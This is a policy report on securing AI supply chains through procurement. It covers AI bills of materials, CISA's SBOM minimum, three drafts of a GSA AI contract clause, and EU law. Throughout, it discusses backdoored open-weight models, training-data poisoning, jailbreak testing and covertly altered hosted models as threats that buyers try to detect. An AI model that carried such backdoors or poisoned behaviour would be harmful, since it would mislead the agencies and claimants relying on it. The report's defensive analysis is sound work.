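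A longer list wouldn't solve everything either, because an AIBOM describes what a system is built from and can't fully capture what it does while running. An AI agent may connect to a new tool or start another agent halfway through a task. If the integrator let the chatbot read live web pages, an accurate AIBOM could record the connection but not the pages behind a particular answer. Raidman had a similar worry about the G7 list.

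Suppliers will often leave some of the fields empty because of trade secrets, particularly for the commercial models that most buyers use. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the final minimum should include these fields anyway, with each gap recorded as a known unknown. They hope that this will gradually embarrass suppliers into disclosing more, or at least change what buyers regard as normal. That may be optimistic, but even if no supplier discloses more, an agency could compare bidders by which fields they leave unknown, which it couldn't do if the minimum omitted those fields.

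### Why they would start with an inventory

In CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape ‘ingredient lists’ for AI models*, Friedman describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which nobody supplies AIBOM data because nobody asks for it, and nobody asks because nobody supplies it. The memo's answer goes roughly like this:

1. If governments require AIBOMs before anyone has agreed what they contain, each buyer will ask for something different. One agency might want the country of origin of every dataset, while another wants hashes and a third accepts a model card. Suppliers would have to repeat the work in different forms, and buyers would need special tools to read the results. Some companies would collect too little, while others would spend money on data that nobody uses. Many would then lobby against the whole idea.
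2. If experts write a specification that nobody has to use, companies have little reason to send people to the meetings. Without a deadline the work drags on, and outsiders start to regard it as an academic exercise.
3. Governments can avoid both problems at first by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory. Each supplier must know what is in its product and be able to answer questions about it, but it can keep the records however it likes. No shared format is needed yet.
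4. Keeping the inventories creates demand for tools and shows which facts suppliers can realistically collect. A working group drawn from industry, government, researchers and users can draw on that experience when it writes the specification.
5. Once the specification exists, contracts can require suppliers to hand over an AIBOM. Buyers can then search for a compromised component themselves instead of asking every vendor and waiting for replies.

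The history of SBOMs partly supports this argument. The 2021 executive order required a definition of the minimum elements before any wider mandate, and by 2024 more than 24 toolmakers had signed up to show their products at a CISA event. But an agreed minimum didn't produce consistent records, and the SBOM tools compared earlier still left out the supplier's name. A specification for AIBOMs would probably reduce fragmentation but not end it.

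The inventory also has precedents. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies that handle card data to list their custom software and the third-party components inside it, without prescribing how. The US Commerce Department adopted a similar approach in its rule on internet-connected cars, which took effect in March 2025 and restricts parts and software linked to China or Russia. Morgan Lewis reports that the department first proposed requiring companies to file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department instead let them certify that they had checked their supply chains and keep supporting records to provide on request.

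Regulators can go further once a record is well defined, as they have with medical devices. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of many connected medical devices to submit an SBOM before selling them, and the regulator may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. A similar rule for AIBOMs would be hard to enforce while people disagree about what makes one deficient.

Finding someone to host the meetings may be the plan's most practical difficulty. Friedman told ReversingLabs that CISA would once have done the job well, but it has lost hundreds of experts, including him. He suggested that an independent organisation could take over, and that the Institute for Security and Technology would be a good fit. The institute therefore has an interest in the memo's recommendation that a non-profit lead the work, though it isn't clear that any other organisation is offering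 to do so.

### The model contract language

The memo includes draft wording for both halves of the plan. A named official would have 540 days to consider 21 suggested fields and publish a specification of the minimum elements of an AIBOM. The suggested fields include the four dataset fields that Friedman and Leiserson think need more work. Within another 180 days, the official would have to order a change to the contract rules so that new AI contracts require an AIBOM.

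This schedule is slow. If Congress passed this language in December 2026, the list would be due in about June 2028 and the order to change the rules in about December 2028. The 2021 executive order allowed only 60 days for defining an SBOM, though that followed three years of industry meetings. The change to the contract rules could also stall, as the planned federal clause on software security did.

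In the meantime, suppliers would work under the inventory clause, which requires the contractor to maintain an inventory of every component in the AI systems it provides, including models, datasets, tools and outside services. The inventory must be "sufficient to enable a timely assessment" of new vulnerabilities and other risks. The contractor must also keep a machine-readable SBOM.

Because the inventory stays with the contractor, the buyer has to rely on an attestation that it exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this, but say that contract law and false claims law can reduce the risk if the requirements are "clear enough". They also suggest outside certification. But elsewhere in the memo they describe such requirements as "intentionally vague" and warn that self-attestation to them may give suppliers too little reason to collect the data. Both points are fair,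 but together they suggest that enforcement in the first phase of the plan would be weak.

Suppose the chatbot's integrator keeps a spreadsheet with the entry "language model, open source". Researchers then find a backdoor in openbase-8b, and the integrator takes three weeks to work out that the chatbot uses that model. The agency would struggle to prove a breach, because the clause doesn't specify how detailed an entry must be or how soon an assessment must be done to count as timely. Assessors would also find "We maintain a sufficient inventory" harder to disprove than LOGZONE's false score, because the statement isn't definite.

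The draft clause has two other gaps. It doesn't oblige the contractor to tell the buyer anything, even though answering questions is one of the memo's main reasons for keeping an inventory. Nor does it require the contractor to record known unknowns, which Friedman and Leiserson elsewhere treat as essential to a complete inventory. A buyer could fix both with a short addition:

> Within two working days of a written question that names a component or gives its hash, the supplier shall state whether the product contains that component or anything derived from it. The supplier shall answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If it cannot determine the answer, it shall identify the missing records.

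The agency could then test the inventory by asking about a component it already knows is in the chatbot, such as the serving library. A late or wrong answer would be a clear breach. A false "no" would also be a specific written statement about a named component, which is a much better basis for a legal claim than a general promise to keep good records.

Friedman and Leiserson see a similar advantage in eventually requiring the AIBOM itself. A buyer can easily tell whether it has received one, and a component that is in the product but missing from the list may be enough to show a breach. But Erfan and colleagues, who measured how incomplete the records on Hugging Face were, warn developers and users not to treat the existence of an AIBOM as evidence that it is complete.

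### The new SBOM minimum and what it leaves to others

The minimum for an ordinary SBOM changed on 29 July, when CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, replaced the 2021 version. It has 17 data fields instead of seven, and six practices. The minimum now includes hashes, which had been optional, as well as licences, the SBOM author's signature and the stage of development at which the author generated the list.

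The coverage rule changed even more. In 2021 a supplier had to list only the top-level components, but it should now list indirect dependencies too. CISA and its partners want a buyer to be able to conclude that its product is safe from a newly reported flaw if the SBOM doesn't list the affected component. This would have helped greatly with Log4j, provided that suppliers' tools found every component.

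The new minimum also covers online services, so the chatbot's moderation company can no longer cite guidance that lets it merely assert that it has an SBOM. CISA and its partners accept that such services change very often and that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm everyone involved, but they leave the details for later.

They also replaced the old rule on known unknowns, which organisations had found ambiguous. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should now state whether it doesn't know the information or is withholding it. Friedman and Leiserson's memo puts both under "known unknown", but the distinction is useful because the buyer needs to respond differently to each case. If the integrator doesn't know who made a package inside the chatbot, the agency has to investigate elsewhere or ask for a replacement. If the integrator knows but won't say, the agency can negotiate, or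 treat the SBOM as incomplete when the missing information is essential.

The same labels would work well in an AIBOM, but they describe only what the author of the record knows. The integrator can truthfully write "unknown" about openbase-8b's training data even though the model's developer knows far more about it than it has published. A dishonest integrator could write "unknown" about something in its own files, and the agency would probably never find out without an audit.

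CISA and its partners discuss AI only briefly. They write that the minimum elements apply to AI software and that AI systems may need additional elements, which their document does not cover. They mention model cards and data cards as possible sources of useful information and refer readers to the G7 list.

An SBOM "may exclude non-code files", although it may include some that matter for security, such as configuration files. It isn't clear whether a file of weights, which contains numbers that a program loads, counts as code, but a collection of old letters plainly doesn't. The integrator could therefore describe the serving library in detail, leave out the language model and the letters used to train it, and argue that its SBOM meets the 2026 minimum. The agency could answer that CISA and its partners say AI systems can be components. To avoid the argument, the agency should state in the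 contract that every weights file and every dataset counts as a component, and name the G7 elements that the integrator must fill in for each.

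## March to November 2026: One US contract clause in three versions

If the benefits agency were federal, it might not have to write all its AI terms itself. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs standing contracts that agencies across the US government can buy from. In 2026 it drafted a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, for these contracts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA planned to use the clause in several of them, including the Federal Supply Schedule, its catalogue of commercial products and services.

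GSA published the first draft on 6 March and allowed two weeks for comments. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that GSA extended the comment period a day before it ended and postponed adding the clause to the schedule. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft came soon after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, following a dispute that reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes".

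A second draft appeared on 17 June. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the draft drew more than 75 comments over the summer. GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, which is an approved departure from its regulations. The deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts, could use the clause immediately and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule on 6 November.

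### What changed between versions

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI capabilities. The June draft was narrower, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A second Wiley alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes how the final text changed the scope again.

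| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities, including AI the contractor uses to do the work | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where their use is incidental | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not the contractor's internal tools |
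| Foreign components | A complete ban | A duty to "maximize" the use of US-controlled models, with room for incidental foreign components | Terms on origin and foreign control, with exceptions to flow-down for fully open models and open components |
| Supplier roles | One, "Service Provider" | Four, each with its own flow-down clause | One, "Subcontractor", which must handle government data |
| Disclosure | A list of AI systems within 30 days of award, and existing documentation on request | Documentation, but no duty to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets | Documentation on request, including methods of testing for bias |
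| Testing rights | Automated tests at any time; suspension until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same right of suspension | Automated tests; suspension at any time |
| Notice of model changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change, plus time to try out a replacement | Crowell & Moring list no change | Within 7 days, for harmful material changes |
| Liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, without a cap, if the contractor breaks the neutrality rules | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Up to 25% of the affected order, after termination for cause |

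The March version of the clause would have covered all three of the chatbot's downloaded or hosted models. From June, the clause covered only language models. That probably excludes the small model behind the search index, which turns text into numbers and doesn't generate any, and it might exclude the moderation model, depending on how that model works. An attacker could still compromise either one.

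An AI writing assistant in a word processor went from exempt to covered. The June draft exempted language models in common commercial products and gave word processors as an example, but the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature.

### What counts as an American model

The March draft told contractors to use only "American AI Systems", which it defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". Crowell & Moring are therefore wrong to write that GSA left the term undefined, but GSA didn't explain "developed" or "produced". Undefined words keep their common dictionary meaning, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the memo that GSA later updated to carry the final clause. A contracting officer couldn't use a dictionary to decide whether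 a model is American if a Texan company designed it, trained it on computers in Iceland and used a text collection from a French university.

The draft also banned any AI component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, suppliers objected that the ban covered even open-source data and research.

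If a French company had made openbase-8b, the open-weight model underneath the chatbot, the March draft would have barred the integrator from using it. If an American company had made it, the integrator would still have had to be sure that no foreign dataset or teacher model had gone into it, and the developer hasn't published that information. The ban therefore depended on the sort of record an AIBOM provides, but the draft didn't require anyone to produce one. A careful integrator might have refused to sign, though one that signed without checking would have run little risk of being found out.

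The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source components and published research, if they posed no security or foreign-control risk. An American openbase-8b would now have been acceptable even if trained on some French text, but a French one would have been harder to defend because the chatbot's main language model is unlikely to count as incidental.

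But the draft didn't ban the French model either, and it set no rule for when "maximize" requires an American one. If the best American alternative cost twice as much to run, or gave wrong advice more often, one contracting officer could insist on it and another could accept the French model. An agency could prevent this disagreement by adding a threshold. For example, it could require the integrator to use a US-controlled model unless that model scored at least three points lower on the agency's acceptance test (an invented figure).

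GSA asked commenters whether the draft dealt with foreign owners who might covertly change a model, and so affect government data or decisions, while the contracting company stayed the same. This is a real risk with a model that runs on its owner's servers, like the moderation model. The risk is much smaller for openbase-8b, because the integrator holds a copy and can check its hash. The French developer could have planted a backdoor before publishing the weights, but it can't alter the integrator's copy afterwards. American ownership doesn't protect against data poisoning either, since an outsider can plant documents in an American company's training data.

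### Three kinds of open model

The final text takes more account of how people publish models. It defines three categories:

| Term | What is public | Nearest part of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Model | The architecture, weights, code for training and running the model, and all the training, validation and testing data | None |
| Open-Weight Model | The weights, but not the training code and data | openbase-8b |
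| Open-LLM Component | Source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it | The serving library |

Contractors don't have to pass the terms about origin and foreign control down the supply chain for fully open models or open components, but they do for open-weight models.

GSA's distinction makes sense for security. Outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for a dataset that turns out to be bad, but with openbase-8b they have only the weights. Even with the training data, they could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

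The category may also be nearly empty. Mozilla examined sixteen open releases, and none came with its data recipe. The Swiss public consortium's model might qualify, in which case the exception would benefit a foreign model but not most American open-weight models.

The missing exception's effect on openbase-8b is less clear. The final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and also handles government data. The developer of openbase-8b does neither, because it put a file on a website and never sees a claimant's question. On that reading, the integrator has nobody to pass the terms to and must deal with the model's origin itself.

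The exception would make more difference if the integrator paid a cloud company to run the model. The cloud company would count as a subcontractor because it would handle claimants' questions. The integrator wouldn't have to impose the foreign-control terms if the cloud company ran a fully open model, but it would for openbase-8b, and the cloud company might then have to answer for a model that it didn't make and whose history it doesn't know.

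### Who has to comply

In March, GSA used a single term, "Service Provider", for anyone who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. The developer of openbase-8b licenses its model to anyone, so it would have been a Service Provider. The integrator would then have been responsible for the developer's compliance with a clause that the developer had not agreed to and might not have known about.

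The June draft had four roles. In the chatbot's case they would have worked out roughly like this:

1. The LLM Developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model. This is openbase-8b's developer, and arguably the integrator as well, since it trained the model further.
2. The LLM System Operator hosts and runs the model, which the integrator does.
3. The LLM System Integrator adapts the model to a particular use. Here too it's the integrator.
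4. The LLM Service Provider delivers the finished product to the government, and once again that is the integrator.

Each role had its own companion clause, so a contractor had to work out which clauses applied to each supplier. The roles describe the work well, but giving a supplier a role doesn't create a contract with it, so the contractors' association PSC (2026) was right to call the flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

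Commenters disagreed about who should carry the duties instead. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers. Companies that deliver finished products would be covered only if they build and run custom systems for the government. Nvidia, the chip company, took nearly the opposite view. Will quotes its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, as writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia publishes its own models, so it had an interest in that position.

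GSA mostly sided with Nvidia. The final text drops the four roles and applies the flow-down duties only to subcontractors that handle government data and work on designing, developing, deploying or running the language model.

This rule is clearly better for protecting data, because a company that never receives the agency's letters can't leak them. But it is a poor rule for secure design. Under the final text, the developer of openbase-8b has no duties, and the integrator has no duty to find out by other means what went into the model. A clause about supply-chain security would have to cover companies that supply components as well as those that receive data.

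The final text requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, and show compliance through its flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of the vetting. This brings signed attestations back into GSA's contracts only months after the White House dropped the common attestation.

### The exemption for trade secrets

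The March draft let the government ask for "existing commercial documentation" sufficient to demonstrate compliance, under appropriate confidentiality protections. It had no exemption for trade secrets. In June, after suppliers objected, GSA exempted proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure.

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy, but the items this exemption covers matter to a buyer in different ways. An agency can test a chatbot reasonably well without its source code, but it needs the weights to recompute a model's hash or scan the file for backdoors. The loss is smaller for openbase-8b, whose weights are already public. For the fine-tuned version, the agency could include the weights in the purchase, as the March draft did by giving the government ownership of models customised under the contract.

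"Trade secrets" is the broadest of the three terms. A supplier could claim that the sources of its training data, its filtering rules or even the name of its base model are trade secrets, though these are most of what an AIBOM is meant to disclose. The agency could prevent this by agreeing before the award that certain facts are not secret, ideally a model's name, version, hash and immediate parent.

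Will's report on the final text doesn't mention whether the exemption remains, and GSA told readers that it didn't expect to post a line-by-line comparison. Koses's January memo suggests using AI tools to compare old and new rules. Contractors should check the wording of their own contracts before relying on the exemption, and agencies should do the same before assuming it has been removed.

### Tests run by the buyer

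The March draft gave the government an unusually strong right to test. The government could run automated assessments of the deployed system at any time, using its own benchmarks, and the contractor had to provide the necessary tools and interfaces. The benchmarks counted as government data, so the government didn't have to show them to anyone.

An agency could therefore choose its own measures, and testing the live system gave it a chance of noticing when someone had replaced a model. The draft also barred contractors from using government data to improve their models and restricted their staff's access to it. These rules should have made it harder for a supplier to collect the test questions from its logs and train on them.

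The June draft made it slightly harder to keep the test questions secret. It required the government to give a contractor specific written notice, and enough information to understand the finding, before the contractor could become liable for removal costs. That is fair to the contractor, but an agency that explains exactly which questions the chatbot got wrong will need new ones for the next test. The agency could instead describe the type of error without disclosing the questions.

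The final text keeps the government's right to automated assessments of "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and other factors it chooses. The list doesn't name security, but the agency could run jailbreak tests under the open-ended category. The restriction to automated assessments matters more, because the clause doesn't clearly give the agency a right to bring in skilled human testers. An agency that wants that right should write it into the order.

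The earlier drafts let the government suspend a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which could lead to a dispute over when the supplier has done enough. The final text lets the government suspend use at any time, so it can act faster after a failed test. If researchers announced a backdoor in openbase-8b, the agency could switch the chatbot off immediately, without first showing that its own copy had the flaw.

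### Notice that a model has changed

The notice rules try to deal with models that change after delivery. The March draft set three periods:

- The contractor had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made the model perform worse.
- It had to make reasonable efforts to let the government try out a replacement model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 days if it was minor.
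- It had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a service provider.

The second is the most useful for security. While both models are running, the agency can ask them the same questions and find out before claimants do whether the new one gives worse advice to people with savings. It can also repeat its jailbreak tests on the new model.

The seven-day reporting rule is weaker than it looks because it depends on the contractor's own judgment. In the March draft, the clock started when the contractor identified a harmful change, so a contractor that never tested its new models would never have anything to report. The final text keeps the seven-day limit but applies it to a "material change that materially increases" bias, with similar wording for weaker guardrails and worse performance. The contractor must therefore judge whether both the change and its effect are material,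 and it has a commercial reason to decide that they are not.

Suppose the moderation company swaps its model and the new one misses twice as much abuse. Even if the clause covers that model, the company may not have measured the difference on the agency's messages, in which case the integrator can't report it. The model change itself would be a better trigger for reporting. The integrator could report every new version of every model before it goes live, include a hash where it holds the file, and let the agency decide which versions to test. Some reports would concern trivial updates, but the agency can ignore those more easily than it can detect a change nobody reported.

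### How little of the clause concerns secure design

Most of the clause is about data. The March draft covered who owns the government's data, where contractors may store it, who may look at it, how the government can export it and when contractors must delete it. The final text adds protection for information that reveals how the government works, even if no single record does so. For example, the moderation company could infer from a sudden run of test questions about an unannounced benefit that a new policy was coming. The final text's definition of this information closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at a listening session in July.

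Data terms can still conflict with how people build AI. The March draft prohibited using government data to fine-tune models, but it also gave the government ownership of models that contractors had customised by fine-tuning. The benefits chatbot was trained on the agency's letters, so a strict reading of the draft could have banned the product the agency was buying. GSA probably meant only to stop contractors from using the letters for anyone else's benefit. Crowell & Moring also describe the June draft as prohibiting training on government data, so an agency that wants a fine-tuned model should give written permission and limit it to that contract.

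A few of the March terms concerned how a supplier designs a system. Contractors had to separate government data from other customers' data using measures such as access controls and encryption. The system had to record a summary of its intermediate steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. If the chatbot gave a claimant wrong advice, the agency could use this record to find out whether the chatbot had looked up an outdated page or ignored the right one. An auditor could also check that the records exist.

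But the March draft doesn't mention data poisoning, backdoors, signed model files or the provenance of training data, so an integrator could have followed every data-handling term in it and still delivered a model with a backdoor. The draft doesn't require an SBOM or an AIBOM, and Crowell & Moring, Will and Wiley don't describe such a requirement in their accounts of the later versions either. The closest requirement in the March draft was a list of all AI systems that a contractor used. The list didn't have to include versions, hashes or base models, so an integrator could have complied by writing "benefits chatbot".

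GSA can fairly answer that it set out to protect data, as the clause's title shows, and that agencies can put security terms elsewhere in an order. The March draft made adding those terms slightly awkward, because it let the parties to an order revise the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and model changes, but not those on disclosure or testing. An agency that wanted an AIBOM would have done best to ask for it in a separate term.

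The liability terms reflect the same priorities. In the March version, the only specific financial penalty was that a contractor that broke the rules on political neutrality would pay the cost of removing the system. A supplier of a compromised model would have faced only the ordinary remedies for breach. The final text caps the removal costs a contractor can owe. On a hypothetical $400,000 order, the contractor would owe at most $100,000, which could well be less than the agency would spend replacing a system that thousands of claimants use.

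### The argument over neutrality

Much of the debate was about the neutrality rules, which come from a July 2025 executive order that OMB's memo M-26-04 also implements. The March draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that didn't favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June version dropped the example but kept the principle. The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

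*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction to the changes. She said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved because the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined. She worried that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final wording still left some room to put political pressure on vendors but would do much less harm than the earlier drafts.

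This affects security too, because the government's right to test and suspend is based on the same vague words. A vendor that expects political tests will resist giving the government the open-ended access to its live system that the agency needs to look for jailbreaks. GSA could separate the two kinds of testing by listing security tests on their own, with their own thresholds.

The March draft caused a related problem by barring systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that developers build many safety mechanisms in during training, which makes them difficult to remove without changing how the model works. The draft did say that contractors wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights, but that leaves little they could do about a refusal the model had learned.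 The ban would also have blurred what counts as a jailbreak, because a user who gets around a refusal that the clause prohibits hasn't bypassed a valid restriction.

### What the rulemaking still has to settle

Some of the suppliers' objections remain. Palantir, a data analysis company, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but also several areas that could keep technology companies out of government work. PSC had asked for a phased timetable, but the final clause became compulsory for new contracts three weeks after GSA issued it. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it.

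GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but hasn't given dates. It will need to say whether the terms on foreign control apply to an open-weight developer that has no contract with anyone, and what a contractor should do if they don't apply. It should also explain how much vetting counts as "best efforts". A small integrator may think reading a model's download page is enough, while a government lawyer might expect the integrator to question the developer and keep the replies.

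Attestations may also need review. Koses's memo restates a rule that GSA's regulations must not require certifications from contractors unless a particular statute allows it. Someone is likely to ask whether a subcontractor's signed attestation counts as a certification.

GSA could also conveniently use the rulemaking to add a minimum record of components. To apply the final text, an integrator already has to know whether its model is fully open or open-weight, and therefore which base model it used. Recording that model's name, version and hash would take a few more minutes and would let GSA search its contracts by name for a compromised model.

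## 2024 to 2027: Europe and Britain put security duties into law and standards

If an American agency leaves a security requirement out of a contract, the supplier usually does not have to meet it. The European Union has put some of these requirements into law, so suppliers must meet them whatever the contract says, and regulators can act on breaches that the buyer never notices. Britain has so far preferred a voluntary code. Under both approaches, legislators have mostly left standards bodies to decide how secure a trained model must be.

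Two EU laws from 2024 matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected hardware generally. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the AI Act's dates. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
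| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets benefits |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

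### What Article 15 requires

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country. The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules may fall outside this category, but one that tells claimants whether they qualify would be hard to exclude. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, as described by the integrator. The agency should agree on the wording of that description before it signs the contract, because a supplier could avoid the high-risk rules by calling the product "general information".

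Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. Providers must also state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and how they measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This helps with failures that security rules tend to miss. If the chatbot gives bad advice to claimants with savings when nobody has attacked it, the agency can repeat the measurement to check whether the integrator overstated its accuracy. However, the integrator chooses the measure and may choose a flattering one.

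The article names five cybersecurity threats, in wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model fail, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these "where appropriate". This is more specific than most of the American texts, but it doesn't define which measures are sufficient. A provider could scan its base model for backdoors, find nothing and argue that it had taken appropriate measures. Since no available scanner can show that a model has no backdoors, a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

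*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with machine learning research and finds shortcomings. "Robustness" is one source of confusion, because researchers use the word for resistance to both accidents and deliberate attacks, while Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. An agency that asked only for "robustness results" might get a test of how the chatbot handles spelling mistakes when it wanted a test of jailbreaks.

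The Act also gives older systems a long grace period. A high-risk system already on sale on 2 December 2027 is exempt from most of the rules until someone significantly changes its design, or until August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. The European Union clarified in 2026 that the exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model sold after the deadline. A supplier could therefore release a product in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to public agencies for more than two and a half years. The supplier would also have a reason to delay a redesign that would improve security. An agency that doesn't want to wait can write the duties in Article 15 into its contract now.

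### A technical file for the regulator

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must compile a technical file, whose contents the Act lists in its Annex IV. For supply-chain security, the most useful parts are:

- any pre-trained models or tools from other companies, and how the provider used or changed them;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
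- the tests carried out, with dated and signed reports;
- the cybersecurity measures in place.

This overlaps considerably with an AIBOM, but Annex IV doesn't ask for hashes or a machine-readable format, so a regulator holding 500 files couldn't easily search them for a compromised base model. The integrator may also have little to write about the data used to train openbase-8b.

The file is for regulators and outside assessors. The buyer gets the instructions for use, which must describe the system's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but needn't explain how the provider built it. A benefits system would normally have no outside assessor. The European Union says biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that can involve one. The integrator would instead assess its own chatbot and sign a declaration that it complies.

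That is close to the self-attestation that the White House dropped, except that the supplier must have the evidence ready when it signs. A regulator can demand the file years later, and an engineer who knows that a test report is false can point to a particular page. The agency should require a copy of the file under the contract, since the law doesn't entitle it to one.

### What a model's maker must tell the integrator

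The integrator needs its suppliers' help to fill in its technical file. Under GSA's contracts, that help depends on what the integrator can negotiate. The AI Act makes that help a legal duty in two ways.

First, anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the provider that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. In the chatbot's case, the duty would give a small integrator much more leverage over the moderation company, which could no longer refuse to discuss the matter. The serving library's maintainers are exempt because they publish free, open-source software.

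The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even free ones. Read literally, the rule would require the developer of openbase-8b to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its model, including companies it has never heard of. It isn't clear how this would work, or whether a standard licence on the download page would count as an agreement.

Second, makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. They must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. That information must include the model's architecture, size and licence, the formats it accepts, and the type and provenance of its training data. Makers may still protect trade secrets, so a company could describe its training data as "licensed and public text" and argue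 that the sources are confidential.

A model is exempt from this second duty if its weights, architecture and usage information are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, unless it is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Openbase-8b would probably qualify. Unlike GSA's exception, this one doesn't require the training data to be public, so the developer of an exempt model can keep the data private and doesn't have to describe it to integrators.

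Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary names large public datasets, so an integrator could search it for one like LAION-5B. It also lists the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%. A developer that trained on text generated by another general-purpose model on the market must name that model, which would reveal some cases of distillation.

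The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. It contains no hashes or list of documents, and if an attacker planted 250 pages on obscure websites, those sites would probably not be in the top 10%. But it does provide some of the information that the integrator had to mark "unknown" in the chatbot's AIBOM. If openbase-8b came out before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

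Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An integrator that never received the required information can complain to the Commission's AI Office. For a customer without a lawyer, this may be more practical than suing.

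The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems built by the maker of the underlying general-purpose model. The office can enter the maker's premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities would supervise the benefits chatbot, because its integrator built it on somebody else's model.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

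The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, is the closest any law in force comes to a general duty of secure design. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design, develop and produce their products with a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Under the requirements, reprinted in Prighter's *Annex I*, products must have secure default settings and go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

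The Act defines "exploitable" but not "known", so this rule keeps some of the weaknesses of a contract clause promising "no known vulnerabilities".

Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM. It has to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). This matches the American minimum of 2021 but falls short of the 2026 one. The Act lets the Commission specify the format and fields later. Manufacturers have to show the SBOM to regulators on request but don't have to give it to customers, so a buyer who wants one must still ask for it in the contract.

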